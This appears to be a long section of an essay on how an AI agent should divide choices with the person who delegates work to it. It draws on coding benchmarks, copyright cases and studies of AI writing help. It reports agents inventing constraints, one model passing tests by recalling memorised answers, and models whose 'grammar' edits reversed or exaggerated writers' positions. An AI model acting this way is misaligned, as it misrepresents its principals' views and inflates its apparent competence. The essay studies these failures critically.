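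Medical ethicists have debated a similar objection to the *patient preference predictor*, a proposed program that would estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, one way to respect such a patient's autonomy is to "get the right answer", but critics think how the answer is reached matters too. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as authenticity, the idea that a decision should fit the patient's preferences, from autonomy as sovereignty, the idea that the patient should weigh the options and decide. Accurate predictions help only with the first. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* similarly argues that a predicted preference differs in kind from one that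 a patient has thought about and authorised.

An incapacitated patient can't be consulted, and according to the survey, a human surrogate does no more for the patient's sovereignty than a program does. The bakery's owner, however, can answer a question in five minutes, so the objection is stronger in delegation, at least for choices that matter to the principal personally.

One response is to treat the wish to choose as another preference. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, bases an objection on higher-order preferences, which can include preferences about how others use one's preferences. If *v* is the loss to the owner from not choosing personally, the expected loss from not asking is *pL* + *v*. Even when *p* is zero, the AI should ask if *v* is greater than *c*.

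This works for an owner who would mildly like to choose the charity, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the owner were travelling and asking took 60 minutes instead of 5, the AI might conclude that it should choose. People don't usually lose the right to make a decision by being hard to reach, so the sorting procedure sets aside reserved choices before weighing whether a question is worth asking.

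Defenders of the cost comparison could reply that the owner exercised this right by delegating the task. That is convincing for the page's layout, which the owner must have expected the AI to handle. It is less convincing for the choice of charity, because the owner may not have realised that the request left it open. But the owner would gain little by delegating if the AI treated every choice as reserved for the owner.

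The principal can list the choices reserved for them. Without a list, the AI should presume that a choice is reserved if it expresses the principal's own values or the principal will have to answer for it to other people. The AI can also ask once which kinds of decision the principal always wants to make. If that takes five minutes and the answer covers 50 later tasks, it averages six seconds per task.

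If a choice is reserved for the owner, it isn't enough for the AI to report what it chose, because the owner can then only object to the decision instead of making it. The AI can build the page, suggest a few charities and leave the charity's name blank for the owner to fill in.

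## Coding tasks with missing requirements

Programming tasks are a good test of the sorting procedure, because researchers can remove information from a task, let an agent attempt it, and run the program to see whether it works. If the framework is right, an agent should do much worse when the description leaves out what the program should do, what goes into it or what should come out, because principals usually care about these things. Leaving out how to organise the code should do little harm, because most principals would regard two programs that behave alike as equivalent. For example, the manager who asked for the export button would notice if customers were missing from the export, but not if a function had an odd name.

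### Hiding parts of bug reports

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examines which missing information does the most damage. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent receives the project's code and a report of the problem, then writes a fix. The fix is then checked with tests that the agent never sees.

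The researchers read experts' comments on 112 especially incomplete reports and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote other reports to hide information from one to three of these categories. An agent built on the open-weight model Seed OSS 36B succeeded on 23.7% of 700 rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% of the full versions.

The researchers divided the blame among the categories using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing credit among factors that work together. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of adding the factors. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 40% with only the message, 30% with only the behaviour, and 60% with both. The message adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is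 25. The behaviour adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15, and the two values add up to the full 40-point rise.

For a set *N* of *n* categories, the value of category *i* is

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N*∖{*i*}</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the success rate when the report contains only the categories in *S*. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

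Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained three statistical models to predict success from the categories a report contained, rather than measuring *v* directly. They then calculated Shapley values for the predictions and averaged the sizes of those values.

| Category | Example of what a report may leave out | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or where the program crashes | 34.0% |
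| Implementation details | Which functions to change, and how | 18.4% |
| Version and environment | Which version of Python the user has | 16.3% |
| Reproduction steps | The commands that trigger the problem | 14.3% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 10.5% |
| External references | The documentation of another library | 6.5% |

This is not the order that the framework predicts. Implementation details should have come near the bottom and expected behaviour near the top.

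The ranking is weak evidence, though. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order only as a trend. The shares also don't show whether a category helped or hurt, because the researchers averaged the absolute values. GPT-5 was allowed to leave a vague description of the expected behaviour in a report that would otherwise sound unnatural, so some of that information may have remained. But it was allowed to do the same with error information, which still ranked first.

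Error information, such as where a program crashes, is also mostly a matter of fact rather than a choice for the user or the agent. An agent without the error message may fail because it can't find the fault, even if it knows exactly what the user wants. The message often shows the expected behaviour too, since someone who reports a crash presumably wants the program to stop crashing.

The implementation details are harder to explain away. Some reports propose a fix, which would help any programmer even if the project's maintainers didn't care which solution the programmer chose. But the hidden tests may also have required a particular solution, which would give an agent that read about it an advantage over one that found a different solution that worked equally well.

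### Questions that users can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also had GPT-5 and a smaller version, GPT-5 nano, write questions about 500 incomplete reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the incomplete one did not.

Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see, copy or do. A user can share an error message, name a Python version, write a ten-line script that reproduces the problem, or run a command and paste the output, but few could say in what order the program's internal components run. The differences between answerable and unanswerable questions were statistically significant but small, and a real user may know things that weren't in the report.

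The sorting procedure would already spare the user many questions they can't answer. If the order of internal components doesn't affect what the user gets, the choice belongs to the AI. If it does, the AI should ask the user about the visible result.

The researchers then trained CLARITI, a questioner based on the small model Qwen3-8B. Training rewarded specific questions that the report hadn't already answered, that the user could answer, and that concerned the categories with high Shapley values. A simulated user answered CLARITI's questions before the agent started coding. The table gives the results on 250 incomplete reports.

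| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three tasks out of 250, so its main advantage was asking fewer questions. If each question takes five minutes of the user's time, as estimated for the export button, CLARITI would save the user about ten minutes per task.

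Bad questions may hinder the agent as well as waste time. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the questioner still asked 2.5 questions per task, but the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks, hardly more than with no questions. The researchers think useless exchanges clutter the information the agent works from.

### Interviewing a client before building

Bug reports concern existing programs, so much of the intended behaviour is already in the code. A client who commissions new software leaves more open. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real Upwork freelancing jobs, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and a folder of files. The folder may include some starter code, but none of the tested requirements works yet.

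The agent first questions a simulated client, a language model that has the complete requirements. A third model, the supervisor, checks each reply before the agent sees it and sends it back if it is wrong or incomplete, or reveals much more than the agent asked for. The supervisor sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions. In 46.0% of these cases a wrong reply became right, and in 2.9% a right one became wrong.

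When the agent decides it has asked enough, the conversation ends and the researchers start two separate runs from that point. In one, the agent builds the software without further help and earns a point only if the software passes every test for the task. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants, and a judge gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. The separation matters because the agent would learn from a question such as "which cancellations qualify for a refund?" that refunds depend on the kind of cancellation.

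| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55.0% | 81.3% |

Four other models had implementation scores between 39.0% and 54.0%. With only 100 tasks, the gaps between neighbouring models could easily be due to chance.

The effect of missing requirements was much larger. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 tasks when it couldn't ask anything, 49 when it could question the client, and 75 when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5, 39 and 71. These results strongly support the prediction about behaviour, inputs and outputs, which the requirements described.

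The benchmark provides less support for the prediction about internal structure, because its design assumes that internal structure doesn't matter. Li, Wang and colleagues fixed how people would run each program, what it would accept and what it would produce, and left the rest to the agent. For every task they also wrote a second program that behaved the same way but had different code, and confirmed that it passed. Choosing an unusual structure therefore didn't lower an agent's score. The results show that agents can usually build working software without instructions about its internals, but they don't show whether the clients would have objected to the code.

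The agents also stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents could infer some of the others from the files.

An agent can recognize that a choice belongs to the principal, ask about it, understand the answer and still write code that contradicts it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if the historical data it received was malformed, and return an empty result if the data was valid but empty. But its code turned malformed data into an empty list and reported no error.

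Li, Wang and colleagues also let two models ask questions while they were coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. An agent that starts coding before it asks may also limit its later choices, as the bakery's AI did when it installed a template that ruled out payment on collection. The study's client knew every requirement at the outset and never changed them, so early questions would probably help less with a principal who needs to see a draft first.

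### Three ways to mishandle a vague request

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) looked more closely at how agents respond to missing or vague requirements. They took 750 short programming problems and made each one vague in three ways. They removed the goal, so that a request to add up the even numbers in a list became a request to "process" the list. They also removed a condition, such as that the answer must be the shortest possible, or replaced a precise word with a loose one, so that "sort" became "organize". A scripted user answered the agents' questions.

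GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the clear problems but only 8.94% of the vague ones when it couldn't ask questions. The gap mostly reflects the missing words rather than the model's ability, because no programmer could tell from "process them" that the user wanted a sum.

Agents that could ask questions varied widely in how many missing details they recovered. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% and took an average of 1.5 turns per detail. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and took 2.4 turns, often because it identified another missing detail only after getting an answer about the first. CodeLlama-70B, a model from early 2024, recovered 38.5%.

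When Li, Wu and Chang examined the failures, they found three common kinds, and each corresponds to a mistake in sorting.

In *assumptive generation*, the agent silently makes an open choice as if custom had settled it, then writes the code. When asked to "organize the list of items based on the 'id'", CodeLlama-70B sorted the items in ascending order. Li, Wu and Chang fault it for not asking about the order, but the original problem didn't specify one either, and programmers usually take "sort" to mean ascending. Custom had arguably settled the order. The agent's mistake was to assume that "organize" meant "sort", when the user might have wanted items with the same id grouped together.

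In *generic querying*, the agent notices that something is missing but asks only "Can you provide more details?" It doesn't list the choices that need to be made, so the user would have to. The question interrupts the user as much as a specific one would, and the user may not know how to answer it.

*Hallucinated constraints* are conditions the agent invents, such as that the data is already sorted. The invented condition rules out the other options, so an open choice looks forced. An agent that writes "I will assume the data is sorted" has at least reported the assumption, which in some tasks would be better than asking. *ClarEval* scores only questions, so it gives no credit for reporting an assumption. In this example, though, the agent could often avoid the assumption by writing code that works whether or not the data is sorted.

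### Tests that reject a legitimate choice

All these experiments use tests to decide whether an agent succeeded. If a test requires something the task never mentioned, the benchmark may count a choice that belonged to the agent as an error.

Tests in SWE-bench Verified often check for requirements that the task description omits. The programmers who originally fixed each problem wrote the tests to check their own solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they reviewed, all of which the model o3 had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it would show the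 type of each value. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name would fail.

Writing new tasks doesn't necessarily prevent unclear requirements. *TestJack* (2026) found them in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, although the benchmark's creators had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them.

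Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to detect unfair tests automatically. They asked two language models to imagine the correct fixes that competent developers might write from the description, and to judge whether all of them would pass. The models labeled each test requirement as settled by the description, settled by convention or existing code, or open. This resembles the sorting procedure but has no separate category for necessity. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

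In one flagged task, a form for choosing dates crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The only requirement in the bug report was that the form stop crashing, but the test also required it to return the text "0-0-0". The form already handled other invalid dates by returning whatever the user had entered, so an agent that followed that convention would have failed the test.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the test requirements flagged as unfair, then retested 2,186 failed fixes from leading agents. On the retest, 61% passed. That is an upper limit on how many were correct, since a looser test can also accept a bad fix. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed fixes passed. Most of these passing fixes came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the fixes that the researchers inspected solved the reported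 case but missed a closely related one, so not every failure was due to an unfair test.

When a project's code shows its conventions, it is reasonable to treat strict tests as a record of what the maintainers wanted, even if the report left it out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, didn't count a gap as a flaw if an agent could fill it by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. But a name such as "get_annotation" usually reflects only one programmer's choice, and the maintainers would probably have accepted another.

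Some agents pass tests for unstated requirements because they remember the answer. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting called "edit_only" from the project's release notes. The tests required this setting, but the description didn't explicitly specify it. A high score on these tasks may therefore show that a model has memorized the original author's choices rather than that it makes good choices itself.

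Vijayvargiya and colleagues used the same tests, which may partly explain why implementation details mattered in their results. If the tests pass when a report mentions "get_annotation" and fail when it doesn't, the name will seem important even if no user cares about it. Repeating the analysis without the flagged tasks would show how much of the effect remains. For now, the prediction about internal structure is plausible but unproven, though the one about behaviour, inputs and outputs has held up well.

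In ordinary delegation, the principal can avoid the problem by giving the AI any tests the work must pass. The AI can then treat the tests' requirements as part of the instruction.

### Internal choices that other people come to rely on

An internal choice can also start to matter after the AI has made it. Suppose the AI puts the customer's email address in the third column of the export, and the manager doesn't mind where it goes. A year later, the finance team has a spreadsheet that sends invoices to whatever address is in the third column. If another AI then rearranges the columns to tidy the file, the invoices will stop arriving.

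*Hyrum's law*, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, concerns APIs, the sets of functions that programs offer to other programs. *Software Engineering at Google* states that once an API has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its makers promised. One of the book's examples is a collection that stores items in no particular order. Programmers know they shouldn't rely on the order, but some programs do anyway. Others use the unpredictable order as a source of random numbers, so making it predictable would break them.

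*Performance Tip of the Week #93* (Kennelly, 2025) describes how Google engineers wrote GoodFastHash, a function that turns data into short codes so that programs can find it quickly. The engineers intended to change the method from time to time and said so in a comment in the code. Other programmers still came to rely on the existing results, both in tests and in systems that stored the codes. Their reliance on those results delayed improvements to the function.

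This is a serious objection to any permanent division between the principal's choices and the AI's. The framework addresses part of it, because the procedure sorts choices when they come up, and changing an existing program is a new choice. The AI was free to pick the third column when nobody used the file. Before moving that column, an AI should check who uses the file now, and it can often avoid the issue by adding new columns at the end. It should also consider how long the program will be used and how many people will rely on it. A script that someone runs once needs much less care than an export that 200 employees use every week.

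Engineers can also stop people from relying on a choice. Google's engineers deliberately added randomness to a later function, absl::Hash, so that nobody could count on getting the same results each time. Kennelly reports that they could then replace the whole method. However, a related design makes some tables of data slower to copy, and Kennelly advises using this protection only for details that are likely to change. It would be a poor solution for the export, because staff would not want a file whose columns moved every day. The AI could instead give each column a clear name and have the finance team's spreadsheet look up "Email" rather than the third column.

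Some internal choices, such as variable names, still belong to the AI. Hyrum's law applies only to what users can observe, and the finance team can't see those names.

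## Writing tasks, where the wording may be the point

Writing is a harder test than programming for a framework that leaves expression to the AI, because readers see every word of a text, while a program's users rarely see its code.

A poet could object that the framework divides the work the wrong way round. Copyright protects expression because that is where an author's own choices appear. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court described expression as the aspects of a work that "display the stamp of the author's originality". Thousands of people have thought of writing a poem about a dead parent, and each poet mainly adds the words. A poet who kept the idea but delegated the words would therefore give up most of their own contribution.

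The same-job test addresses part of this objection. If a good paraphrase wouldn't do the same job, the principal chooses the wording, as with the notice ending a contract. But that notice is an exception in the framework. If most writing is like the notice, the general rule is misleading.

### Three texts for one bakery

Suppose the bakery's owner asks an AI for three texts: a description of a lemon cake, an apology to a couple whose wedding cake collapsed, and a report on whether to start selling gluten-free bread.

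The cake's description has to be right about the ingredients, the size and the price. Beyond that, "a sharp lemon sponge with buttercream" and "lemon sponge, tart and light, with a buttercream filling" would probably sell about the same number of cakes, so the AI can choose between them without mentioning it.

In the apology, a few words can decide who takes the blame. "We are sorry that we didn't support the top tier" accepts it, while "we are sorry that you were disappointed" avoids it, so the owner has to choose between them. If the AI knows that the owner accepts the blame, it can draft three letters that all say so. The couple may still care who chose the words, because an apology is partly evidence that someone has thought about what went wrong, though other couples would care only about the refund.

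The owner won't mind whether the report says that demand is growing or that more customers are asking. But the owner might decide differently after reading "customers want gluten-free bread" than after reading "eleven of the forty customers we asked said they might buy it." Neither the owner nor the AI is free to choose between those two sentences, because the evidence supports only the second. How certain a report sounds therefore has to match the evidence, even though it looks like a matter of style.

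### Whether prompts determine the expression

Copyright lawyers are arguing about a related question, whether a person who instructs an AI determines the resulting expression. American law does not recognize the AI as the author. Stephen Thaler applied to register an image and named his software, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

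*Allen v. Perlmutter* concerns what the human can claim. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture because Allen wouldn't exclude the parts Midjourney had generated, so he sued. The Office defended its decision in a January 2026 brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*.

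Allen had entered prompts at least 624 times. He refused to disclose them, but said they described things like the scene, tone, use of colour, composition and style or era. The Office argues that these are ideas, which Midjourney turned into expression. As evidence, it points to twelve images that Midjourney made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All show a green, owl-shaped ceramic jug, but the jug's shape, shade of green and eye colour vary. More detailed prompts didn't reliably give more control. A request for a happy white bunny with "low ears" produced several with high ears and one that looked unhappy.

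The Office compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. It also cites *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), in which a company's representative told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author, because she had only described what the company wanted and had done none of the coding. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), by contrast, a man who assembled a series of maps and directed a printer in specific detail could be an author, because the printer only had to transcribe his work.

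In reply, Allen relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Supreme Court held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, could be its author even though a camera formed the image. Allen argues that an author needn't physically create the work, and that his choices of scene, tone and style expressed his own conception. The Office accepts that authors may use machines. But Sarony determined details of the picture by posing Wilde, selecting the costume and arranging the light. Allen didn't claim to have specified the number of people in his own image, the colours of their dresses or the position of the light sources.

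Allen also argues that artists can adopt results they didn't plan. He cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), where the court suggested that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the slip that resulted as his own. The Office replies that the remark was about accidents in a person's own work, and that approving someone else's expression doesn't make a person its author. Allen conceded that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

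The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and the court appears not to have ruled since. A ruling may not settle much for writers, who can now tell an AI to change the second sentence and leave the rest alone. The Office sets aside newer systems that let users edit an image step by step in plain English, and it notes that nothing suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th.

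The instruction for the owl pictures was underspecified, since at least twelve results satisfy it. That may not matter to the principal, because someone who needs a picture of any owl jug would accept all twelve. Allen's 624 attempts are good evidence that he cared about details his prompts had not fixed, though they are poor evidence that he controlled the picture. A writer can likewise care about a tone they can't describe, so an AI shouldn't assume that whatever the prompt leaves out is unimportant.

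### Control through revision, or through the question

Hugenholtz thinks the Office pays too little attention to what happens after the first prompt. Seeing an unexpected draft or editing one may give the user a new idea, which leads to another prompt. The "creative distance" between the prompts and the result shrinks as the user prompts again, selects, edits and adopts a version. Hugenholtz would therefore treat Allen's picture as Allen's work. He also points out that the Office doesn't ask photographers to disclaim the parts of a photograph that the camera produced. The comparison fits prompting less well, because a photographer can usually see the scene before pressing the button.

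Hugenholtz agrees with the Office about a single simple prompt. A law firm in Prague asked an AI for an image of two people signing a contract, showing only their hands. The local court held that this request was at best an unprotected idea. But the Beijing Internet Court recognised a person as the author of an image they had reworked through repeated prompts.

A rough calculation suggests that revision matters more than selection. Someone who picks one of *N* drafts can settle at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* independent yes-or-no choices, or about 3.6 for the twelve owls. Midjourney gave Allen four images for each prompt, at least 2,496 in all, but picking one of them settles only about 11 such choices, and a detailed picture contains far more. Editing has no such limit, because a writer can change any word. The calculation leaves out whatever Allen achieved by rewording his prompts, and it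 treats all choices as equally important, although a single yes-or-no choice determines whether the bakery's apology accepts the blame.

A writer can also control a text without choosing its words. The nineteenth-century jurist Josef Kohler separated a work's outer form from its inner form, the interwoven ideas beneath the surface. Hugenholtz suggests that in AI-assisted work, the inner form comes from the series of prompts. Suppose the bakery's owner decides that the apology should begin with the couple's wedding day, then explain the mistake, and mention the refund only at the end. The owner has chosen much of what makes the letter theirs, even if the AI writes the sentences.

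Lemley places the human contribution earlier, in asking the right question. He thinks that asking for a new pop song takes little creativity, but asking for one in the user's own style, with a certain mood and particular lyrics, may take a good deal. He would accept very narrow copyright protection for this effort, covering neither the ideas in the prompt nor the expression the AI supplies.

Lemley's account fits the cake description well. If the owner knows that customers worry that the lemon cake is too sour, most of the skill lies in asking for a description that reassures them. The account fits the apology less well, because the couple will read only the answer.

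### What approval settles

This can still matter even though the owner reads and approves the letter before it goes out, because approval can mean at least three things.

*Ownership* concerns who holds the rights in the text. In the Office's view, approving a text doesn't give the user those rights, whereas Hugenholtz counts adopting it as one of several steps that together can make the work the user's. Ownership matters little to the bakery, since nobody is likely to copy its apology.

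*Responsibility* is about who has to answer for the text's effects. If the owner signs a letter promising a full refund, the couple can reasonably expect the money, even if the owner never read that paragraph.

*Endorsement* means agreeing with what the text says, which requires having read and understood it. An owner who skims the letter and misses a sentence blaming an employee is responsible for that sentence but does not endorse it. Someone who sends a printed condolence card may endorse the verse without owning it, and a novelist may no longer endorse an early book they still own.

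Approval therefore makes the AI's choices the principal's, in the sense that matters here, only if the principal noticed them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested how much approval reveals. They asked 1,501 British adults to respond to three political proposals each by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons, and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's own paragraph. Writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between the two versions.

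Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63.0% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they preferred it because they thought it reflected their opinion better. But when 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from, the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on scales of 0 to 100. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

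The average shift towards extremity was small, and it doesn't prove that the AI versions were less accurate. Röttger and colleagues compared those versions with the writers' own text, which may have understated some writers' views, since a person with firm views and little practice at writing could easily sound unsure. Even so, many writers endorsed paragraphs that gave readers an impression the writers had said they wouldn't want to give.

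In a second experiment with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more often than writers who saw no notice, and their preference for the AI's version didn't reliably change. In a third experiment, instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the effect. Training a separate model to help select drafts did reduce it, but writers then liked the AI's paragraphs less.

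The notice described a general tendency without identifying any particular sentence, so it was much vaguer than a disclosed assumption. An AI could instead tell the owner, "You wrote that the supports may have been too weak. I wrote that they were." The owner could accept or reject that change in a few seconds. Röttger and colleagues didn't test notes of this kind, so it isn't clear how much they would help.

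### Changes in meaning, voice and variety

In another experiment, reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, while the other 45 had no AI. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who had the AI write much of their text than among those who worked without it.

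The two results may be compatible. The models in Röttger and colleagues' experiment always received the writer's position in some form. In the happiness experiment, participants could simply ask for an essay, and a model that hasn't been told what someone thinks may default to balance. If so, the writer left the essay's main point open, and the AI chose it. But participants also decided how heavily to use the AI, and those without strong opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them, which would also produce more neutral essays.

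The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written without AI. The bakery owner might similarly be pleased with an apology that doesn't sound like them. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that writers have kept the choices they care about. The heavy users' answers come closer to measuring a sense of ownership than Röttger and colleagues' preference figures, though feeling that a text lacks your voice isn't quite the same as feeling that it belongs to someone else.

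Limiting the AI to editing doesn't necessarily protect the writer's meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with experts' comments on each, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models changed the essays much more than the students did and moved them in a similar direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's premise.

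The researchers measured most of these shifts by converting each essay into a list of numbers that represents its content. These numbers can also reflect changes in style, so they don't show how often an edit reversed an argument. The models were also small, and stronger ones may follow narrow instructions better. But a change in style can matter even when the argument stays the same. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. That might be harmless in a report, but an apology that replaces "I forgot the supports" with "a structural failure occurred" no longer admits fault.

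AI help can also make different people's writing more alike. In Röttger and colleagues' main experiment, readers' ratings varied less for the AI versions on 22 of 29 measures, partly because the models changed weak writing most. Confidence ratings rose by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unusually unconfident, but by only 2.6 for those who had already seemed very confident. Among the essays on happiness, heavy AI users' essays clustered tightly, while those by people who had used AI only for information or advice were as varied as the essays written without it.

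The same-job test can miss this effect because it covers only one principal and one text. A hundred bakers might each accept a description that calls their lemon cake "zesty" without seeing the other ninety-nine. The loss to each baker is usually small, but it is larger for someone writing an application or a political letter, where sounding like everyone else may defeat the purpose.

### Missing details in a research report

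The bakery owner cares mainly about the research report's content. Wen and colleagues, whose research agents usually failed to notice that details were missing, also provide some evidence about which details matter most in such reports. To decide which details to remove from their test questions, they compared researchers' first and final questions to a research agent. The first questions often lacked three kinds of detail: the scope, such as a time or population; the precise technical terms; and preferences about the answer, such as its format. Wen and colleagues scored each answer against what the complete question had asked for.

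The researchers sorted the agents' behaviour into three classes. An agent could *ask* the user for the missing information, *assume* something and say so, or be *unaware*, answering with no sign that it had noticed the gap. The table gives results for one collection, ResearchQA, when they removed or blurred every such detail they could.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, vague question | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
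|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Deciding silently differs from being "unaware" because an agent that decides silently has noticed a choice and judged it not worth mentioning. The proportions depend on the questions. On another collection, DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu-8B stated an assumption in 51.0% of its answers to the vaguest questions.

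An answer to the wrong question can look as sound as an answer to the right one. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the operation from the question, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the experiment, the agents' citations supported their claims about as often for vague questions as for complete ones. So the bakery's owner couldn't tell from the quality of the references that a report on gluten-free bread had covered supermarkets instead of small bakeries.

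Removing the scope or the technical terms usually lowered scores more than removing preferences, which often had no statistically significant effect. This fits the idea that the principal should decide what a report is about and can leave much of its form to the AI. But the scores mostly measured whether the answer contained the right information, so they would barely reflect whether a reader disliked its format or tone.

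Hugenholtz thinks copyright's distinction between idea and expression works best for informative works, such as news reports and scientific publications, because a reader can extract the message from the words. In art, idea and expression can be impossible to separate. The original rule for delegation seems to be limited in the same way. It works for the report and most of the cake description but fails for the poem.

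### Letting the purpose decide

A revised rule for writing is that the purpose of a text determines how much of its wording belongs to the principal. The AI can estimate this by imagining an accurate paraphrase and asking whether

1. readers would believe or do anything different
2. readers would care who had chosen the words
3. the principal would feel that the text was no longer theirs.

If all three answers are no, the AI may choose the wording. If only the first is yes, the principal needs to see the phrases that make the difference, unless the evidence already settles them. If the second or third is yes, the principal should choose the words, or at least decide whether to let the AI choose them.

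| Text | Purpose | What the principal settles | What the AI may settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake description | Help customers choose | Price, and any claim the bakery must honour | Most of the wording |
| Research report | Help the owner decide | Question, scope and important terms | Wording, within what the evidence supports |
| Opinion article | Persuade readers of the author's view | Position, its strength and the order of the argument | Phrasing that the author then checks line by line |
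| Apology | Show that the owner accepts the blame | What to admit, and the words | Spelling and layout |

The kind of text suggests its purpose but doesn't settle it. If a bakery is famous for the rude jokes on its cake labels, customers may buy the cakes partly for the jokes, and the owner may want to write every one. An apology for a ten-minute website outage may need only to be polite and accurate, so the AI can write it.

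When the AI can't tell whether the wording is the point, it should ask about the purpose instead of the words. A 150-word apology contains too many choices to discuss one by one, but the owner can quickly say whether they want a finished letter or help writing their own. The owner also has to answer to other people for an apology, which is already a reason to presume that its main choices are reserved for the owner.

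If the owner wants to write the letter, the AI can still help by asking what went wrong and what the owner would like the couple to know, then putting the answers in order without replacing the owner's phrases. It can also mark each correction separately, so that the owner doesn't miss a change from "may" to "did" among the punctuation fixes. The essays on happiness offer some support for this, since people who used the AI mainly for information or advice were as likely to recognise their own voice as people who had no AI. But they had chosen to use it lightly, so the method may not fully explain the result.

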